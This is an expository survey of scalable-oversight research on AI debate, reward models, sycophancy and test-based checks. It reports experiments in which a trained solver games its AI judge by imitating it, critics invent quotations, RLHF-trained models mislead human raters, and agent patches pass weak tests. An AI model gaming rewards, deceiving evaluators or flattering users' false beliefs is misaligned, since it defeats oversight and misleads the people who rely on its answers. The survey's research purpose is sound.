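Many of the best-known results come from QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used its science-fiction stories. The debaters, mostly members of a university debate team, read the whole story. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which a computer had confirmed were exact.

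Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then obtained good results with stronger language models as debaters. The table shows how often their judges chose the correct answer from two options.

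| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate made up for much of what the judge was missing. More persuasive debaters improved the judge's accuracy, but more persuasive consultants reduced it.

In both studies, an answer counts as true if the story supports it. This rule is sensible for fiction, since nothing outside the story determines what a character did. Michael and colleagues chose fiction partly so that judges could not answer from what they already knew. But under this rule, the experiments measure how well a judge can learn what a text says from two people or models who have read it. They cannot show whether debate would expose a mistake in the text.

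Khan and colleagues' quotation checker has the same limit. It marks a quotation as verified if it exactly matches part of the story, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. A match proves that the words are in the text, but not that the passage is representative or that the next sentence doesn't reverse its meaning. An opponent can correct a misleading quotation by quoting the next sentence. But if a factual page contains a mistake and never corrects it, the opponent has nothing to quote against it.

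Checking quotations still helped. Judges did best when debaters could only quote and worst when they could only argue, because free argument made the wrong answer easier to defend. Some judges also believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. Khan and colleagues say that without verified evidence, a debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not tell. They expect useful debates to rely on evidence such as "trusted sources or data", so someone must still decide which sources to trust.

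That decision is wrong for the false page about the bridge. Suppose a judge choosing between 1932 and the true year, 1936, picks the year on the page 60% of the time without a debate and 88% of the time with one, the rates at which Khan and colleagues' human judges picked the answers supported by stories. The checker would mark "opened in 1932" as verified, and the judge would choose the true year 40% of the time without a debate and 12% of the time with one.

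If 95% of such pages are right, debate is still well worth using, because its overall accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.12, or about 84%, compared with 59% without it. But as debate gets better at recovering what a text says, the accuracy of the result depends more on whether the text is true.

### Judges who can see everything the debaters see

Hiding a story from the judge gives the debaters an advantage that is easy to measure. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) asked whether debate also helps when the debaters' only advantage is greater ability. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and models of equal or lower ability as judges. In three tasks, the debaters had read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and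 questions about images, the judge and debaters saw the same material.

Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly beat asking the judge directly only when the article was hidden from the judge, and even then it did not work as well as letting the judge read the article. On the other tasks, it made little or no difference compared with asking the judge directly. Much of the benefit in the story experiments therefore probably came from getting hidden text to the judge.

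The comparison with consultancy also favors debate, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is a worse adviser than most people would choose. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is much like a consultancy judge. But a real chatbot normally picks its own answer, so its errors are mistakes rather than assigned positions and, on most questions, less frequent.

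Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge found consultants equally convincing whether they had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When one debater chose its answer and another had to oppose it, the judge followed the first debater less often than it had followed the consultant. This made the judge slightly less accurate when that debater was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Opposition therefore helped against sincere mistakes, at least when the opponent was assigned the other answer. A debater assigned 1936 would argue for the right year even if it believed the answer was 1932, but this requires someone to have already listed 1936 as an option.

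### Claims about the world, and people who already have views

More recent studies have used questions about the real world. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had labeled true or false by checking them against scientific articles. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite relevant sources.

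Each person judged a claim, took part in a debate or consultancy, and judged it again. The table shows how often they were right before and after.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points, but its 4.7-point lead over consultancy was not statistically significant for skeptical judges. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

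Under consultancy, judges' average accuracy changed little because they mostly moved toward whatever the consultant argued, whether it was right or wrong. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants. Combining their figures shows that judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong.

These figures also show how much the comparison depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. If a consultant is right with probability q, the judge's expected accuracy is

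0.84q + 0.37(1 − q),

which reaches debate's 70.1% when q is about 0.7. With a consultant that is right more often than that, people would do better to listen to the consultant alone. This assumes that they would respond to it in the same way, and a sincere consultant may be more persuasive when wrong than one with an assigned answer. Debate is most valuable when an adviser's reliability is low or unknown.

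The labels in this experiment come closer to the facts than those in QuALITY, because scientific articles report observations of patients and viruses. But the labels still depend on what the articles say, so if the articles are wrong about a claim, its label would be wrong too. Debaters who cite the same literature would probably defend that label well.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 people and a range of AI judges. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements on 100 subtopics of little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each side had to stay consistent with a broader view of the topic, such as the false view that supersonic aircraft never existed, so judges heard a coherent case for both the falsehood and the truth.

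In the main debate condition, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Under consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The 8.8-point difference in final accuracy between the two groups is weaker evidence than the 16-point gain from debate, because the groups started from different levels and the percentages imply only about 92 and 80 people. Judges who answered a question on a related subtopic after the debate were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

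Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. When judges were not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also gave some judges instructions that included a false general belief. Among these judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

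Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. This fits most of the evidence. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to learn, and the judges with false beliefs had been told to hold those beliefs. They were also told to revise them if the arguments were strong enough, so their results may partly reflect how they weighed two conflicting instructions.

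Judges can also respond to things unrelated to the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation alone shifted human verdicts by 8.6 points.

### Critics whose claims the judge can check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed two of the artificial features of earlier experiments. No model had to defend an assigned answer, and the judge could see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, while a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer.

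The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with colored grids. Test cases or hidden solutions determined which answers were correct. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognizing correct solutions and another for recognizing incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

They also read transcripts to see whether judges worked through the problem themselves or only summarized what the participants wrote. The last two columns show how often judges worked through the problem when their verdict was right.

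| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
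| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than it did without one.

Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. There were also only five pairings, and the largest improvement on code fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. But the explanation is plausible and easy to test in advance. A developer can measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

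Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings. When a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can work through that case, and further argument adds little.

These tasks are well suited to debate because the problem statement determines the right answer. The judge has all the information it needs in the context and lacks only the skill or patience to find the error. The earlier argument about two worlds with the same context doesn't apply, because whether a program meets the stated requirements doesn't depend on which world we are in. The year a bridge opened, by contrast, doesn't follow from the question, so a critic can't prove it to a judge by reasoning alone.

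### Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, but most experiments have not used it for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash using the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed.

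In ordinary training with an AI judge, the model writes a solution, and its reward is the share of the judge's eight verdicts that call the answer correct. In debate training, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it. If six of the eight verdicts favor the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in either kind of training.

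Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and it began to insert comments that imitated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's verdicts also became less and less related to whether answers were correct. With a critic, both the judge and the solver stayed accurate for much longer.

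| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate before the same judge | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The 2-point improvement is small, and the greater benefit is that accuracy did not collapse afterward. This matters because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

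The critic learned to point out real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. In one version, Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this instruction. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

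When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them even though it had the solution and could easily have checked. Verifiable evidence therefore helps only if the judge checks it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues caution that mathematics may be a favorable case for debate, and that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when a question has no checkable answer. If training used debate to reward answers about when obscure bridges opened, a critic that knew no more than the solver could still learn to win arguments without learning the dates.

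### When debate adds contact with the facts

Taken together, the experiments suggest that a fact changes the verdict in three steps. A debater has to know it or be able to find it, that debater has to gain by raising it, and the judge has to confirm it. Suppose a model knows the right year for 30% of obscure bridges. It raises the error in 90% of the cases where it knows the year, and the judge confirms the correction in 80% of the cases where it is raised. The debate then corrects

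0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 22%

of the false dates. A second debater with the same knowledge doesn't change the first number. If the second debater knew the year for an independently chosen 30% of bridges, at least one of them would know it 51% of the time, and the debate would correct about 37%.

The story experiments make the first and last steps easy by giving the debaters the text and the judge a quotation checker, so their high accuracy is a best case. Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful pairings show that debate can fail when the critic has no advantage and the judge stops checking. If both answers assume the false year, the second number is close to zero, whatever the debaters know.

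The last step matters even when an opponent does object. A debater who says that the city's records give 1936 may be right, mistaken or just trying to win, and a judge who can only read the transcript can't tell which. Debate may still make the judge more accurate on average, if debaters make such statements more often when they are true. In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, human judges improved without source text to check, although they were still wrong 42% of the time.

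A judge who can open the city's records can check the year in the question about the bridge. For questions like this, a developer should therefore let debaters reject the premise, give them access to different sources, and have the judge look up the records they cite. The debaters might then argue about the year instead of the ferry and the trade.

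## Reward models trained on preferences and correctness labels

People can check some answers about bridges against a city's records, but training a chatbot takes far more scores than people can supply. Developers therefore collect a limited set of judgments and train a reward model to predict them. They use the model's scores as rewards in training, or to pick the highest-scoring of several generated answers (best-of-N selection). When the judgments are people's ratings, training on the reward model's scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

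### Two ways to fit a reward model

A preference model learns from comparisons, in which raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, describe the widely used Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

where r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two answers. Training makes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) as small as possible on average.

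Suppose 100 raters compare the ferry story, which accepts 1932, with an answer that corrects the year to 1936. Seventy-five see only the question and the false page, and choose the ferry story. The other 25 look up the opening date and choose the correction. The best fit sets σ(r(ferry) − r(correction)) to 0.75, so the false answer's reward is higher by ln(75/25), or about 1.1. The correction would get the higher reward only if more than half the raters chose it.

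The formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so if both answers accept 1932, the raters' choice provides no information about whether that year is correct.

A correctness model learns from answers labeled right or wrong. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, define its reward r as the estimated probability that an answer is correct. With a label z of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

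−[z log r + (1 − z) log(1 − r)].

If a fraction q of the labels for an answer are "correct", the average loss is smallest when the reward r equals q. So if nine out of ten annotators trust the false page and label "the bridge opened in 1932" correct, a well-fitted model gives that answer a reward of 0.9. Among correctness models, outcome reward models score only the finished solution, while process reward models score every step.

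The training data for both kinds of model reflect the facts only through the raters or records they came from. But a reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it also has parametric knowledge. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example from a reward model based on Qwen3-32B. For a question about the capital of Italy, the answer "Rome" got the highest reward, and adding that Rome is also known as "The City of Love" lowered the reward.

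### Removing or changing the question

Xu and colleagues tested what correctness models respond to in mathematics. They changed the input as follows and measured how the rewards moved:

1. Sample 32 solutions to each problem and record the reward r for each.
2. Change the question by removing it, swapping it with another problem's question, or replacing its numbers with random ones.
3. Separately, cut the solution by removing the first half of its steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.
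4. Record the new reward r* and compute |r − r*|.

Among the cuts, removing the question generally changed the reward least, and removing all the steps changed it most. Swapping the question had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers in the question had a larger one, especially on the school problems in GSM8K.

The researchers then used the rewards to select solutions. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for two of their setups. In the first, a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model chose among 16 solutions from a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. In the second, an 8-billion-parameter reward model chose among eight solutions from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model.

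| What the reward model saw | Strong solver, best of 16 | Weak solver, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Full solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

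Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models "prioritize structural consistency over causal correctness" and that the question matters little. With the weak solver, however, selection added 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0. The drop was only 0.4 points with the strong solver, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion because selection had added just 2.1 points, so no change to the input could have reduced the gain by much.

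The remaining gain doesn't show that the reward model ignores questions. Solutions often restate the problem, for example by multiplying 14 items by $3, so a reader who hasn't seen the question can reconstruct much of it and check the arithmetic.

The other two changes to the question are evidence against Xu and colleagues' interpretation. A solution is wrong if it answers a different problem or uses the wrong numbers, so even a perfect grader would change its scores after either change. With a swapped question, it would have no correct solution to select. The reward model for the weak solver behaved much like this, as its selections with swapped questions were no better than unselected answers. The models therefore do compare the question with the solution, and the data support the narrower conclusion that they reward solutions that fit the question and have complete reasoning.

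Fit is the right standard for these tasks because the prices in a word problem don't have to match real ones. But a factual question can contain an error. If a reward model treats the year 1932 in a user's question as it treats a price in a word problem, an answer that repeats the year will fit better than one that corrects it. Xu and colleagues' experiments include no such questions, but several studies of agreement with users do.

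### Agreement with the user as a learned reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's view at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) traced part of it to the preference model used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the rewards the preference model gave to answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user.

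The preference model favored the agreeing answer over a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually favored it, but still chose the agreeing answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The agreeing answers had an advantage because the researchers had used another preference model to pick each one from 4,096 candidates. The 95% figure is therefore partly the result of comparing polished answers with terse ones.

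Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred corrections that included explanations overall, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. More ratings of this kind would not fully correct the preference model.

Later work suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than this might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three large collections of human preferences. An LLM judge labeled the validity of each user's claims and rated how far each answer agreed with them. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

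| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In much of the data where agreement is preferred, the user is right, so agreeing is the correct response. A reward model can still learn from such data to reward agreement in general. It would then score responses correctly for most users, but it would also reward agreeing with the user who has the wrong year for the bridge. The validity labels also depend on the judge, so a user's false claim is labeled valid if the judge shares the misconception.

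Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models directly. They used only questions for which a model gave the right answer the highest reward when the user made no suggestion. Then they added a suggestion to the user's message. The table shows how often the model favored the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
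|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |

The right-hand column should be 100%, since every model already favored the right answer without a suggestion. DeBERTa's 60% means that it often favored a wrong answer even after a correct suggestion, so some of its 63% is probably instability rather than deference. AllenAI-Llama-8B shows deference more clearly, because it almost always favored the right answer when the user suggested it but switched away from it more than half the time when the user suggested a different one.

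### How training amplifies the preference

A reward for agreement matters more once a developer optimizes for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze training that raises rewards while keeping the new model close to the original. In the ideal case, the new model gives answer y with probability

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × e^(βr(y)),

where a larger β means stronger optimization. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the agreeing reward minus the correcting one.

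Suppose a model accepts a user's false claim 30% of the time, β is 2, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. Training raises the odds of acceptance from 0.43 to 3.17, so the model then accepts the claim 76% of the time. If correction scores 1 point higher instead, the model accepts the claim about 5% of the time. A model that always accepts the claim would not change in either case, because it never produces a correction for training to reinforce.

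To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which a user proposes a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers endorsing the user's false belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

As best-of-N selection drew on more candidates, the selected answers endorsed the false belief more often on prompts where endorsement had the higher average reward, and less often on the other prompts.

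An average over all prompts can hide this. In the example above, if agreement earns the extra point on 35% of prompts and correction earns it on the other 65%, the overall rate of agreement stays at about 30% after training, even though the model has become much worse on a third of the prompts and much better on the rest. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, however, a model fully trained with RLHF endorsed false beliefs more often overall than its predecessor.

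Optimizing answers with Claude 2's preference model also had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N selection made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion, but that during reinforcement learning the model became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because a rater who holds the misconception in the prompt will prefer an answer that repeats it. The large gap for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, is consistent with this conjecture. But the three collections also differ in their subjects and instructions, so the comparison supports it only weakly.

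An AI judge's instructions can introduce the same reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, because judges applying them tended to favor sycophantic answers. They then had Claude Opus write grading instructions for these values. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

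The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and on a matching set that favored the opposite value. The first group of models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The difference was small but positive for all 20 values, and it grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000. Twenty values chosen at random produced differences in both directions, so the result is a reason for caution about particular instructions, not about AI judges in general.

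### Raters who approve wrong answers

Models can win approval for wrong answers in ways other than agreeing with the user. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing. Their models answered questions about the QuALITY stories and wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems. People had three minutes to judge each story answer and could consult the story. They had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

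| Task | Reward in training | Change in approval of all answers | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Model of people's verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories | Model of Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's answers were barely more accurate after training. The last column covers only questions it got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from how it presented its errors. On the stories, it learned to invent more convincing quotations and argue consistently for one answer. Its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

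If a developer collected new ratings from these people, the labels would contain many of the same mistakes. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to give high scores to well-supported falsehoods.

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes whether ordinary RLHF would produce this result. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the story questions received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the story itself. The code also cut the story so short for the model in training that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it.

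Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups, which used Chatbot Arena preferences. They used a newer model, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and let the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, the model learned little.

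The critique's explanation of the cause is persuasive. Without the story, a reward model can't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so it can only reward arguments for sounding right. Giving it the story let the reward depend on the text that determines the correct answers to these questions.

The human results are still evidence about raters. Invented quotations misled them more often after the model was trained, even though the raters had the story. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the programming task, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Their rerun suggests that ordinary training may produce misleading answers less often than Wen and colleagues' results imply, at least when the reward model has the relevant document.

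### Remedies and their measured effects

One group of remedies removes shortcuts that have nothing to do with the prompt. If raters usually choose longer answers, for example, a reward model can do well by favoring length. To counter this, Liu and colleagues added answers written for other prompts to the training data. An answer to the actual prompt is always labeled better than one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts are labeled a tie, regardless of length or formatting. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank better answers above worse ones.

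This trains the reward model to score answers partly on whether they fit the prompt. The ferry story fits a question about why the bridge opened in 1932, so it would win every added comparison, just as the correction would. The method therefore gives no additional reason to prefer the true year.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from a trained reward model. They averaged the model's internal states separately over examples with and without a feature, such as an expression of doubt, and took the difference between the two averages as the feature's direction. They subtracted the part of each state that lay along this direction before computing the reward.

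The method worked well for expressions of doubt. Before the change, prefixing a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because they often preferred a confident wrong answer. Afterward the drop was smaller, and accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench stayed at 70.1%. But the method could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The models represent agreement with a user similarly whether or not the user is right.

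Shapira and colleagues derive a more selective penalty, which they have not tested in training:

corrected reward = r − λ × A, for prompts that express a false belief,

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. They calculate the smallest λ that stops training from increasing agreement. In the earlier example, in which agreement earned 1 extra point, λ would be 1 and the model would go on accepting the false claim 30% of the time. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement did reduce sycophancy.

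The penalty applies only to false beliefs, so a developer must know which beliefs are false. Someone has already checked the collected misconceptions, but when a user's question gives an opening year for an obscure bridge, the developer must find out the real year before deciding whether to apply the penalty. Applying it to every prompt would also penalize agreement with users who have the right year.

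Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, added more factual information to the labels instead. They collected questions from Tencent's search engine, along with documents and answers. One annotator marked whether the documents supported each sentence of an answer. A second annotator, who could search the web or consult reference works, then judged whether the sentence was true and gave a reason. In one of their examples, a document correctly states that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, and an answer wrongly infers that Orwell wrote it that year.

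The reward model learned to make the same judgments in the same order, first support, then reasoning, then truth. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well it found false sentences. This score combines the share of false sentences the model catches with the share of sentences it flags that are in fact false, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | F1 for false sentences |
|---|---|
| One correctness score per answer | 0.256 |
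| A correctness label per sentence | 0.319 |
| Labels for support and correctness, with reasons | 0.338 |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.345 |

Labeling each sentence produced most of the improvement. The separate judgment about support added less, although the model needs it to represent a sentence as supported but false. The scores are also low. If precision and recall were equal, the model would catch only about a third of the false sentences, and only about a third of the sentences it flagged would be false.

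When Ma and colleagues trained a reward model with reinforcement learning and rewarded only correctness, it became worse at finding false sentences, which were rare in the data and therefore easy to miss. It improved only after they added an extra reward for identifying false sentences and a penalty for missing them.

Even so, training a chatbot on these rewards, together with those from a second model that scored usefulness, improved the correctness of its answers by up to 30.3%. But the reward model's input doesn't include the annotators' web searches, so when it scores an answer about an obscure bridge, it has only the retrieved documents and what it learned in training.

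## Testing a score for truth, and checks that reach outside the context

A developer can find out whether a score follows truth or context by testing it on both true claims that the context contradicts and false claims that the context supports.

### Crossing truth with context

Suppose the developer has confirmed in the city's records that the bridge opened in 1936. A crossed test then works as follows:

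1. Write a true claim, "the bridge opened in 1936", and a false one, "the bridge opened in 1932", in the same style.
2. Prepare two versions of the web page that differ only in the year.
3. Score each claim with each page, which gives four scores.
4. Repeat this for many questions and average each of the four scores.

Imagine that the averages are as follows.

| | Agrees with the page | Disagrees with the page |
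|---|---|---|
| True claim | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| False claim | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The average effect of truth is the gain from replacing a false claim with a true one while agreement stays the same:

½ × [(0.92 − 0.80) + (0.55 − 0.20)] = 0.235.

The average effect of context is the gain from agreement while truth stays the same:

½ × [(0.92 − 0.55) + (0.80 − 0.20)] = 0.485.

Truth affects this score, perhaps because the scorer has memorized some of the right years, but agreement with the page affects it about twice as much.

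Suppose the developer uses the score to choose between the two claims, and every score equals its average. The true claim scores higher when the page is correct (0.92 to 0.20), but the false claim scores higher when the page is false (0.80 to 0.55). If 95% of pages are correct, the developer chooses the true claim 95% of the time, but never when the page is false.

The two effects predict both results. With a correct page, the true claim leads by their sum, 0.72. With a false page, its lead is the effect of truth minus the effect of context, which is −0.25. On average, the true claim can beat a false page only if truth has the larger effect. Real scores vary, so some true claims would still win by luck. If each score varied independently and normally with a standard deviation of 0.15, the true claim would win about 12% of the time with a false page.

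Lee and colleagues' experiment with swapped reference answers had this crossed design. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, their SciQ results imply a truth effect of 0.02 and a context effect of 0.93 for GPT-5, compared with a truth effect of 0.49 and a context effect of 0.48 for GPT-4o.

### Why ordinary test sets hide the problem

In most test sets, nearly all the contexts are correct, so true claims agree with them and false claims don't. The developer sees only the 0.92 and the 0.20. A score that responded only to truth or only to context could produce those two numbers, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these two kinds of score.

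A score that favors agreement with the context can still look accurate on a test set with few false contexts. If 50 of 1,000 questions came with a false page and the score chose wrongly only on those, the developer would see 95% accuracy and might assume that the errors were random. Reporting accuracy separately for questions with false contexts would reveal the pattern.

The labels can also hide this problem. One prompt in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes an instruction to assess faithfulness "even if the introduced information might be true in the real world". In one of the labeling prompts that Valjakka and colleagues tested, the judge is a "hallucination auditor" that compares each answer with a reference. These instructions are reasonable for measuring faithfulness. But using such labels to decide which claims are right would make the invented score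 appear correct on all 1,000 questions, including the 50 with a false page.

To build a crossed test, someone must first use an external check, one whose result depends on something outside the context, to establish which claims are true.

### Running the code

Running a program shows whether it produces the expected output on the inputs tried, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing its author's explanation is. The program may still fail on other inputs, and the expected outputs may themselves be wrong.

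SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from Python projects. AI agents write patches for them, and a patch passes if it succeeds on tests taken from the projects. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote additional tests and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, most of them from 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

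One issue involved passing a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if someone supplied the password as a number.

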